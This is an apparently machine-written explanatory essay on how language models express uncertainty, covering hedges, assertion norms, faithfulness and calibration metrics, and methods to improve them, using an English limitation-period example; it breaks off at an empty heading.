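# How Well Language Models Express Uncertainty and Qualification in What They Write

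## What an unqualified statement says and the ways to qualify it

Writers qualify a claim by saying how sure they are of it, when and for whom it holds, and what it is based on. Lawyers, doctors, auditors and scientists learn to do this as part of their work. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write about the same subjects, but they often state a claim without qualification when they are unsure of it or when it holds only under certain conditions. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT got 67% of them wrong, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer (as recounted in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). Models have become far more capable since, but *Hallucinations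 Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports only a weak match between how sure the leading models are and how sure they sound.

### One sentence of advice, rewritten five ways

Suppose someone in a dispute with a supplier asks how long they have to sue and is told, "You have six years to bring this claim." This assertion is unqualified because it has no hedge and doesn't state when it holds. It may well be correct. Section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, which applies in England and Wales, bars an action on a simple contract once six years have passed since the cause of action accrued. Advicenow, a legal information site for the public, gives the usual limit as six years from the breach.

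But the same Act sets other periods for other claims. A policyholder claiming damages for an insurer's late payment has one year from the date of full payment. For some loans with no fixed repayment date, the six years start only when the lender demands repayment in writing. A claim on a "specialty", which includes contracts made by deed, generally has a twelve-year limit (Gough Square Chambers, 2018).

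Here is the sentence again, qualified in five ways:

- With a hedge: "You probably have six years to bring this claim."
- With a scope condition: "If the law of England and Wales governs this contract, and the parties did not make it by deed, you have six years from the breach to bring this claim."
- With its basis: "You have six years to bring this claim, under section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980."
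- With a competing view: "You have six years to bring this claim, counting from the supplier's refusal to deliver in March 2023. The supplier may argue that it first broke the contract in June 2021, so that your time runs out in June 2027."
- With a disclaimer: "You have six years to bring this claim. This is not legal advice."

The reader learns from "probably" only that the writer is unsure. The doubt could be about the law, what kind of contract this is, or when the breach happened, so the reader can do little about it except consult a solicitor.

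A scope condition states when, where, for whom or on what assumptions a claim holds, and even a writer who is certain of the claim may need one. When a rule has exceptions, adding a scope condition is usually better than adding "probably". "Probably six years" slightly misdescribes the law, which sets six years for an ordinary contract and twelve for one signed as a deed, and does not leave the period to chance. If the answer states that condition, the reader can check whether the parties signed their contract as a deed and so whether the answer applies.

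Naming the statute lets the reader check the advice. Anyone who looks up section 5 will also learn when the time limit starts to run, which the advice left out. But the writer may have cited the wrong section, and a confident reference to the wrong one may do more harm than no reference at all.

Readers learn that somebody will dispute the answer, and that 21 months are at stake, only from the version that includes the competing view. A cautious client would file before June 2027 to avoid having to resolve the dispute.

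The disclaimer adds almost nothing for this reader because it is a general warning about the whole text and would apply equally well to right and wrong answers.

### Hedges and boosters

Lakoff (1973) introduced the term "hedge" to linguistics in *Hedges*, applying it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was writing more about categories than about doubt. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a chicken, and a chicken a better example than a bat, so he let the truth of "an X is a bird" vary between 0 and 1 and asked how small phrases change that value. "Sort of a bird" is true, or nearly true, of a chicken. It is false of a cow, and also of a robin, which is simply a bird. His hedges include words that strengthen a description, such as "very" and "really", as well as words that weaken it, such as "sort of" and "roughly".

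Later linguists gave more attention to the speaker's commitment. Fraser's 2010 definition of hedging, quoted in Malmström's study of sermons, covers weakening either the meaning of an expression or the force of the whole speech act. "You have roughly six years" makes the number less precise, while "I think you have six years" keeps the number exact but weakens the writer's commitment to it. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) uses "hedge" only for weakened commitment, which is the useful sense for judging advice.

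One account sorts hedges into two groups. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think" and "I believe", present the speaker as holding only a weak attitude to the claim. Evidential hedges, such as "apparently", "reportedly" and "perhaps", point to a source of evidence that people usually regard as unreliable. Some qualifiers, such as "frankly", belong to neither group because they don't weaken the claim. The same word can also hedge in one conversation and not in another. "Jane probably left" is a hedged answer to "Who left the party?" but a plain answer to "Who probably left the party?", which is a question about probabilities. Similarly, when a client asks for the odds, a lawyer who replies "you will probably win" may be entirely sure of them. Software that measures caution by counting words like "probably" will get such cases wrong.

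Boosters, unlike hedges, are words with which writers express certainty and claim common ground with their readers. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, a study of 240 research articles from eight disciplines, gives "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate" as examples. Hyland also interviewed researchers, and one sociologist said, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". So a booster is an unreliable sign of certainty even in careful human prose.

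Writers also have mixed motives for hedging. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), Hyland describes three: to state an uncertain thing accurately, to protect their reputation if the claim later fails, and to show respect to readers who will want to judge for themselves. How much they hedge also depends heavily on what they are writing. In 56 research articles, he counted an average of 14.6 hedges per thousand words, with 20.0 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Across three disciplines, he found hedges almost three times as common in articles as in university textbooks. That seems right, since a textbook mostly sets out what a field has already accepted. Unqualified statements are appropriate for settled knowledge, but they cause problems when writers use them for anything else.

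### What a flat statement conveys about the writer

Many philosophers hold that a sentence with no hedge implies something about what the writer knows. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. He explained this by saying that anyone who asserts something implies that they know it. Peter Unger added that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any flat statement, and that the speaker can't reply that they never claimed to know. A speaker who switches to "I think" or "probably" is making a weaker claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects these observations as evidence for Timothy Williamson's proposed rule that one must assert something only if one knows it.

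In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) compared assertion to a game and looked for the rule that defines it. He later compared asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. Many people balk at saying flatly, before a lottery draw, that a particular ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. If they are right to, then a very high probability is not enough for a flat assertion. This matters for language models because a model has at best a high probability to support its answer.

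On this account, a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one, as van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse*. His *Hedged testimony* argues that hedging also changes what the listener may reasonably believe and lowers the speaker's responsibility. A client who reads "You have six years" can reasonably put the date in a diary and stop thinking about it, but "I think you have six years" doesn't justify doing that.

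Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject the rule. They think people can properly assert things on little evidence. In one of their cases, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Someone asks who will win, and Mandelkern and Dorst find "It'll be Claire" a fine answer, even though her chance of winning is one in four. In another, a quiz contestant says she does not know when the Seven Years' War began. The host tells her to guess, and she does nothing wrong by answering "The war started in 1760." On their view, people should say what they believe, belief requires little evidence, and speakers trade accuracy against being informative.

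Defenders of the stronger rule reply that these are guesses and predictions, which have lower standards. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has found a way to separate guesses from "real" assertions without stipulating that the real ones need knowledge. That seems fair, but the dispute is still open.

This dispute may not matter much for written advice. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that the standard for assertion varies with context, and that it drops where everyone involved understands that certainty is not available. The quiz host knows the contestant is guessing, but a client reading a letter about a deadline has no such knowledge about the writer, and will naturally take an unqualified statement as something the writer has checked. Whether a language model can know or assert anything is a separate question, but the client's expectation comes from the form of the sentence, which is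 the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

### How developers make an assistant model

A developer begins with pretraining, which means running an enormous quantity of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question about time limits, it may produce three more questions, because that is often what comes next on a web forum.

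Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers requests. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good responses. Preference training typically follows. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant's high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score reflects what the raters preferred, so truth raises it only as far as they could recognise it. If they preferred crisp answers to careful ones, the assistant will learn to give crisp answers.

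Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that has to pass tests. The score then comes from the check rather than from anyone's preferences. There is rarely such a check for a question about one client's limitation period. Companies mix and order these stages differently.

To write an answer, the finished model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Someone who asks the model the same question twenty times, each time in a new conversation, may therefore get several different answers. Researchers call this procedure repeated sampling.

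### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's *intrinsic confidence*, meaning how strongly the model favours an answer, by asking it the same question many times and checking how often the answers conflict. Answers that differ only in wording, such as "six years" and "72 months", count as agreeing. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly from the model, although companies that sell access to the strongest models often do not expose them. Neither method measures whether the answer is correct. A model that picked up a wrong date in training may repeat it in every sample and so appear very confident.

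*Decisiveness* is how likely a claim sounds to be true, judged from its wording alone. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona et al., 2024) assesses it claim by claim. In the paper's example, a model answers that Barack Obama is an American politician, and that it thinks he was born in 1961 but is not sure. The first claim is decisive and the second much less so, and a single score for the whole response would hide the difference. Researchers usually have another language model estimate decisiveness. A response is faithful when the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence in that claim.

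*Perceived confidence* is how sure human readers think the model is, so measuring it requires asking people. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty in seven languages. They then asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to give its answer of being correct. English readers gave ranges about 23 percentage points wide on average. When the wording was meant to convey high certainty, Japanese readers gave lower figures than readers of the other languages. Interpretation also depends on the topic. According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people read "possible" as a higher probability when the subject is deafness than when it is insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common.

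The three can differ for a single answer. Suppose a client uploads a contract and asks an assistant how long they have to sue. A researcher puts the same question to the model twenty times: eleven answers say six years, six say twelve and three say one. Intrinsic confidence in "six years" is therefore 55%. The client sees the answer "You likely have six years to bring this claim", and judges who see only those words think the claim is about 75% likely to be true. The client, who has used the assistant for months without catching a mistake, takes it to be about 95% sure.

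The client's estimate of the model's confidence therefore differs from the model's actual confidence by 40 points. Half of this gap comes from the wording, and a developer could close that half by training the model to hedge in a way that matches its confidence. The other half comes from the client's history with the product, and better wording might not reduce it. None of these figures is the chance that the answer is correct, which is a question of calibration. The model could answer six years every time and still be wrong, because the period is generally twelve years if the parties made the contract by deed.

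## Whether a model's words match its own confidence

In the limitation example, the answer's wording conveyed about 75% confidence, but the model's intrinsic confidence was 55%. Researchers use gaps like this to calculate a faithfulness score.

### Scoring a single answer

Most of this research uses the definition in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, by Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva. To score an answer, a researcher splits it into claims and gives each one two numbers between 0 and 1.

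Intrinsic confidence is the share of 20 new answers that do not contradict the claim, and decisiveness is the probability that its wording suggests. The faithfulness of the answer is one minus the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose an assistant writes, "You have six years to sue. I think the supplier first broke the contract in June 2021." Judges rate the first claim at 0.95, but eight of the 20 new answers are compatible with it, so confidence is 0.40 and the gap is 0.55. They rate the second at 0.60, and twelve of the 20 are compatible with it, so there is no gap. The average gap is 0.275, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.725.

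That score looks respectable even though the answer badly overstates its main claim, because the well-hedged date raises the average. The formula also doesn't account for direction, so an answer that understated the model's confidence by the same amount would get the same score.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva measure a model's confidence by counting contradictions among its answers, because models often give the same answer in more or less detail. Suppose a model, asked where Barack Obama was born, replies "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half. An older method treats two answers as the same only if each implies the other, so it would give a low confidence score here. The two replies don't conflict, so counting contradictions gives a high score, which seems right.

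### Scoring a whole model

Averaging these scores over many questions would overrate some models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is about 1 on every question, so its average faithfulness roughly equals its average confidence. It would therefore look very faithful on easy questions.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore use a second measure, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results with equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95. Its average is 0.5, which they treat as the baseline.

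A model that attaches the same "maybe" to every claim scores 0.75, even though readers can't use its hedges to tell which claims it is more confident in. Its decisiveness is always 0.5, which is never more than 0.5 away from its confidence and is 0.25 away on average. This contradicts *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, in which Yona, Geva and Matias describe 0.5 as the score of any strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence.

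So a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could mean that a model has learned to hedge the right claims, or only that it hedges more. Telling these apart requires checking whether the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence.

### What models score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models current in early 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Ultra, on two sets of factual questions. PopQA asks about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions comes from real users' queries. With a standard prompt, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because none of them hedged. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, one model named Harold Pinter without hedging. When the prompt told it to express uncertainty, it named Alex van Warmerdam instead, with "I believe" and "probably". The standard prompt asked for at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging a little.

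Asking models to hedge helped in some cases. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.63 when the prompt also included worked examples. But even then, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models often hedged when their answers were consistent across samples and didn't hedge when their answers varied.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 16 models and ten sets of questions covering mathematics, science and common sense as well as trivia. When not asked to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of four simple requests, chosen separately for each model and question set, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. Across question sets, a model's average decisiveness had little relation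 to its average confidence. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always rise together.

They also tried three techniques that developers use to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. One, which has the model list relevant facts and reflect before it gives its confidence, cut GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Another cut it to 0.13. The third, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities, had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues conclude that work on accuracy will not produce faithfulness by itself. That is probably right, but the size of these drops is doubtful. For answers that make a single claim, even the worst possible wording would average about 0.2 if all ten bins contained answers, so empty bins probably helped lower the score to 0.13.

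By 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias put the typical score of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. This is a poor result, because adding the same "maybe" to every answer would score 0.75.

All these scores also depend on the judge of decisiveness, which is a language model. Yona, Aharoni and Geva compared their judge's ratings with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely", and found general agreement. But when Liu and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 short answers, they found that the 2024 judging set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own. Their set-up reached 0.68 on 800 longer texts, which people had rated for *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024). By June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.88 for short texts with a newer judge, in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in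 Large Reasoning Models*.

Small differences between the older scores are therefore weak evidence. The main 2024 finding is more reliable, since any competent judge would rate an unhedged sentence as decisive.

### Letting each model give hedges its own meaning

Everything so far assumes that a hedge signals roughly the same confidence from a model as from a person. A reader could still rely on a model's hedges if this were false, as long as the model used them consistently. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 80%, and a reader who knew this could interpret the word correctly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) applied this more generous standard to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of these studies.

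They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was unsure. For every hedge that a model used at least ten times, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing it, and called this average the *marker internal confidence*. If GPT-5 writes "likely" in 30 sentences and its average confidence in them is 0.7, then "likely" has a marker internal confidence of 0.7 for GPT-5 on that set of questions. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

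Within one set of questions, each model's hedges had fairly consistent meanings. The average confidence for a hedge differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied these averages to a different set of questions, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what GPT-5 means by "likely" in trivia could not rely on that meaning in another subject.

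Gemini 3.1 Pro had much lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all expressed nearly the same confidence. The standard deviation of their average confidences was only 8% of the mean, and when every hedge has about the same value, that value can hardly shift between subjects. Within each model family, the larger models' hedges tended to be more stable across subjects but less distinct from one another.

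Most models kept their hedges in a similar order from task to task. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the rank correlation between tasks was 0.88. When Liu and Cohan removed the "no hedge" marker, the correlation fell to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A few models, such as the small Qwen3-1.7B, kept their order even without the marker. For the others, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedged, but very little from which hedge it chose.

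### Raising faithfulness with a prompt

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. Liu and colleagues tested whether models hedge more faithfully when prompts appeal to metacognition, the psychological term for awareness of one's own thinking. Their method, MetaFaith, uses a master prompt to have a strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write instructions for the model they want to improve. The most effective instructions describe that model as highly sensitive to its own confidence and give it examples of hedging language. A developer then puts an instruction in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question. This requires no training and works on models whose internals are secret.

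On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 with a simple request for hedges to 0.75, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. Accuracy hardly changed. Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

The appeal to self-awareness accounts for only part of this. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the examples of hedging, GPT-4o mini still scored about 0.69, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from showing the model how to hedge. A model would also score exactly 0.75 by calling every claim a toss-up. GPT-4o mini may not have done this, but the score can't rule it out.

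Later results give more reason for doubt. Liu and Cohan gave a prompt of this type to four models and found that their hedges became harder to tell apart by average confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of average confidence across hedges fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. Gani and colleagues tried the same approach on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The prompts improved accuracy but barely changed faithfulness. Metacognitive prompts seem to bring a model's tone closer to its average confidence without doing much to match each hedge to the model's confidence in that specific claim.

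### Training a model on its own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, change the model itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds training examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim by checking it for contradictions against other sampled answers.
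4. Look up a hedge for that level of confidence, in a table drawn from research on how people interpret such words. "Possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" anything above 0.90.
5. Write the hedge into the claim and put the answer back together.

They did this ten times for each of 5,654 PopQA questions and then trained the model further on the results. The answers were so short that they could skip the second step. Correct answers weren't needed, because the hedges depend only on how consistent the model's answers are. On a single high-end chip, producing the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half.

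The two OLMo 2 models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially. The smaller model's score rose from 0.53 to 0.79 and the larger model's from 0.52 to 0.78. A third model, Tülu 3 8B, reached 0.71. The larger OLMo model scored almost as well on two question sets it had not trained on, and a different table of hedges worked equally well. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence at the end ("It is likely.") took less work but helped less.

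These scores are only a little above 0.75, but here other evidence suggests that the hedges vary. On PopQA, the larger OLMo model used all nine levels in the table. When Eikema and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the common answers tended to be worded more confidently than the rare ones. In most of the worst failures, the model was too cautious, hedging answers that it gave consistently.

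Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions. However, an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name, however heavily it was hedged. "It is unlikely that Woody Allen directed it" would count as correct if Allen was the director.

The trained model's answers are often strange. Its answer to who directed *Two of Us* was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." More than half of its PopQA answers were worded as "impossible" or "almost impossible". If a model names ten different directors in ten attempts, its confidence in each is 10%, which the table translates as "impossible". But calling an answer impossible means claiming to know it is false, when the model is only guessing. "I don't know, possibly Bryan Elsley" would be far more honest. The formula can't easily distinguish ignorance from confident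 denial because it puts both at the same end of one scale.

Yona, Geva and Matias point out that fixed training examples can also go out of date, because the right hedge depends on the model's current confidence and further training changes that confidence. If a developer trains a model to say "possibly" about a fact and the model later learns that fact properly, the hedge no longer fits. The developer would have to regenerate the examples as the model changes.

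### Steering the model's internal activity

A third approach adjusts the model's calculations as it writes, without retraining it. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered with a lot of doubt and questions that it answered with very little. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to the model's activations made its answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them firmer.

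They found such a direction in each of three small open models, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

Without intervention, the models' expressed doubt did not match their real doubt very well. Ji and colleagues measured real doubt by grouping sampled answers by meaning and calculating how widely they were spread. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between real and expressed doubt was 0.59 on one set of questions and only 0.05 on another. To reduce the mismatch, their method uses the direction to push the activations towards doubt when a simple statistical model flags a question as likely to produce a wrong answer. It pushes harder the more the language model's real doubt exceeds its expressed doubt.

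Averaged over three sets of questions, confident wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, and the average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.55. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. So only about a third of the drop in confident wrong answers came from wrong answers that now carried a hedge. The other two thirds came from the model refusing to answer. Refusing may well be better than a confident error, but the aim was to get models to express doubt while still answering.

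As a check, Ji and colleagues also pushed the activations in a random direction whenever the detector went off. On Natural Questions, this cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the doubt direction cut them to 26.2%. On the easiest set, the random push did nearly as well as the doubt direction. Some of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing the model at the right moment. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on answers about a sentence long.

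### Whether agreement among samples is confidence

All three methods use agreement among repeated answers to measure the model's confidence, but agreement may reflect something else. A person who gives the same answer twenty times may be sure of it, or may just have a habit. The amount of agreement also depends on how much randomness the software allows when it picks each word.

Gani and colleagues compared three ways of estimating a model's confidence on the same pieces of reasoning. One used the probabilities of individual tokens, another combined those probabilities with the model's activations, and the third resampled each step of the reasoning and checked whether it came out the same. For single steps, the correlation between estimated confidence and decisive wording was 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for the method that added activations, and 0.16 for resampling. A model could therefore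 look moderately faithful or hardly faithful, depending on which estimate the researcher picked. The correlations should have been similar if all three methods measured the same quantity.

Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that they left other estimates of confidence out of their main experiments because these matched the models' wording poorly. Choosing the estimate that best matches the wording will tend to make models look more faithful than they are.

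Yona, Geva and Matias don't need the agreement between a model's repeated answers to count as a belief. On their account, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. This is a limited claim, but anyone can check it, and it is somewhat useful. For example, a client who learns that the assistant would have said "twelve years" almost as often as "six" has good reason to call a solicitor.

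### Doubt as a style

A model could also raise its score by learning which questions usually call for a hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias call this a fundamental scientific risk and give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. Doing so would raise a model's score on PopQA, where most of the questions are about obscure things. The effects of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did carry over to other questions, but those were trivia too, so the model might have been hedging on rare topics there as well.

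Training a model on step-by-step reasoning can make it sound less certain without lowering its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared ordinary versions of two small models with versions that other researchers had trained on two million examples of such reasoning. The reasoning-trained versions wrote phrases of hesitation, self-questioning and correction much more often. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, as estimated from its activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The training examples were full of phrases like "wait, let me check", and the model apparently learned the phrases without the doubt that had prompted them. Yona, Geva and Matias cite two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, so the effect may depend on how a developer trains them.

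To find out whether a model can detect its own internal state, researchers need tests it can't pass by following a general habit. They could insert a concept directly into the model's activations and check whether the model detects it, or test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model given the same evidence. Yona, Geva and Matias list both as promising, along with games that reward a model for judging its own confidence correctly. None of the faithfulness scores above comes from such a test.

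### Why faithfulness may be easier than truth

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithfulness is nonetheless easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because a model only has to match its words to its own confidence, and the information for that is inside the model. If its confidence in an answer is 0.6, it needs to detect that level and choose a suitable hedge, whether or not 0.6 is the right level. To eliminate errors, it would have to detect which of its answers are wrong, and they doubt that models contain enough information to do so.

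A researcher can calculate a model's confidence by sampling twenty answers, but the model normally writes only one, and the information in the other nineteen may not be available to it as it writes. Ji and colleagues trained simple probes to estimate both kinds of doubt from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written a word. Steering with these estimates worked less well than steering with the sampled values, but it still reduced confident errors by more than a tenth on two of the three question sets. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of the larger OLMo model to predict its confidence as a number, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA. These results suggest that at least some of the information is available to the model, so faithfulness seems possible in principle.

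They hope that faithful models, whose words match their confidence, could answer more questions without misleading people. A model that has to avoid every error must withhold many correct answers along with the wrong ones, whereas a faithful model can offer them all with suitable hedges. They compare the faithful model to a doctor whom patients trust because she separates a firm diagnosis from a hunch. A reliable signal of confidence would also help agents, which are models that use tools such as web search. An agent that can't detect its own uncertainty will look up facts it could have recalled correctly, skip searches it needs, and have no good way to choose between its memory and a web page that contradicts it.

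They reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by saying that a model can hedge one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly. That is a fair reply, but the methods tested so far don't produce such text. All three studies worked mainly with short answers to factual questions, and nobody has shown that the methods work on a ten-page report.

Even a well-placed hedge expresses only how much doubt there is. Yona, Geva and Matias accept that this is not enough, since a model may be unsure because it lacks a fact or because the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may want the date of the premiere or the date of general release. "Probably 4 November 2001" is a poor answer, even if it is faithful, because it doesn't specify which date is meant. Adding a scope condition, as in "The premiere was on 4 November 2001", removes the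 ambiguity, but faithfulness scores don't measure that improvement.

The most serious limitation of faithfulness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that has learned from conspiracy forums and is very sure of something false. Hedging would misrepresent the model's confidence, so to be faithful it must state the falsehood plainly. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge will fix them. These mistakes can still harm the reader. If a model is asked twenty times how long a client has to sue over a contract and always answers "six years", it is faithful to give that answer without a hedge. But if the contract is a deed, the limit is twelve years, and a client who relies on the answer in the eighth year gives up a claim they could still bring.

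## Whether a model's words match how often it is right

A client can learn from a faithful hedge that the assistant might have answered differently on another try. To decide whether to rely on the answer, the client also needs to know how often answers worded that way are right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about legal deadlines, puts "probably" in every answer, and gets 60 right. If readers take "probably" to mean a 60% chance, the assistant is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence equals the share of its answers that are right. But a solicitor with time to check only 50 answers can't tell from the hedges which 50 to check. The hedges have no *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

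A second assistant also gets 60 right, but it uses two phrases. It uses "almost certainly" for 50 answers, which readers take to mean 95%, and 40 of these are right. It uses "likely" for the other 50, which readers take to mean 70%, and only 20 are right. This assistant is overconfident at both levels, but its hedges are more useful because the solicitor can find 30 of the 40 errors by checking only the "likely" answers.

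Researchers usually measure calibration with *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. The first assistant's calibration error is zero, and the second's is 0.225, the average of its gaps of 0.15 and 0.30.

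The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. The first assistant scores 0.5 and the second 0.71.

A developer could fix the second assistant's calibration just by replacing its phrases with ones that readers take to mean 80% and 40%. The calibration error would fall to zero, but AUROC would stay at 0.71 because the answers would still be in the same two groups. Discrimination is therefore much harder to improve than calibration.

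ChatGPT rarely hedged and was often wrong in the March 2025 test of news citation that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran for the Columbia Journalism Review. Even if all its hedges were on wrong answers, only 36% of its unhedged answers were right, and nearly nine in ten of its errors came with no warning. The test is old now, but it is an unusually clear case in which unhedged wording gave readers almost no information about whether an answer was right.

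### Turning hedges into numbers

To calculate either measure, researchers need a number for each hedge. Mielke and colleagues (2022) used only three levels, classing answers as confident, uncertain or "don't know". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had a model state its own confidence.

The simplest way to convert a hedge into a probability is to look it up in a fixed list of phrases and the probabilities that people assign to them. One popular list has 18 phrases and comes from a survey of more than 120 people. It lacks phrases such as "if memory serves", so researchers often ask a language model to judge the whole sentence instead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* gives the example of "I am not very sure", which the model might convert to 0.3.

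 That 2026 evaluation also describes a third route, which is to learn the conversion from examples.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a converter of this kind, called a mapper. They had four leading models write answers at different levels of confidence, paid people to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, and trained a small language model to predict the ratings. On new sentences, its predictions were typically about 7 points off the average human rating. GPT-5 was off by about 14 points when they simply asked it for a rating, and by about 17 when they used the decisiveness prompt from the 2024 faithfulness study.

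The comparison makes the mapper look somewhat better than it is. Tao and colleagues threw out ratings that were far from the average for each confidence level and kept only 12,762 of 50,000, so the filtering partly created the consensus that the mapper predicts.

A single number also can't represent disagreement between readers. "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% to one person and 70% to another. Terranova and colleagues therefore convert each hedge into a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1. The curve's average shows how confident the phrase sounds, and its width shows how vague the phrase is or how much readers differ.

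### Seven languages and four signals

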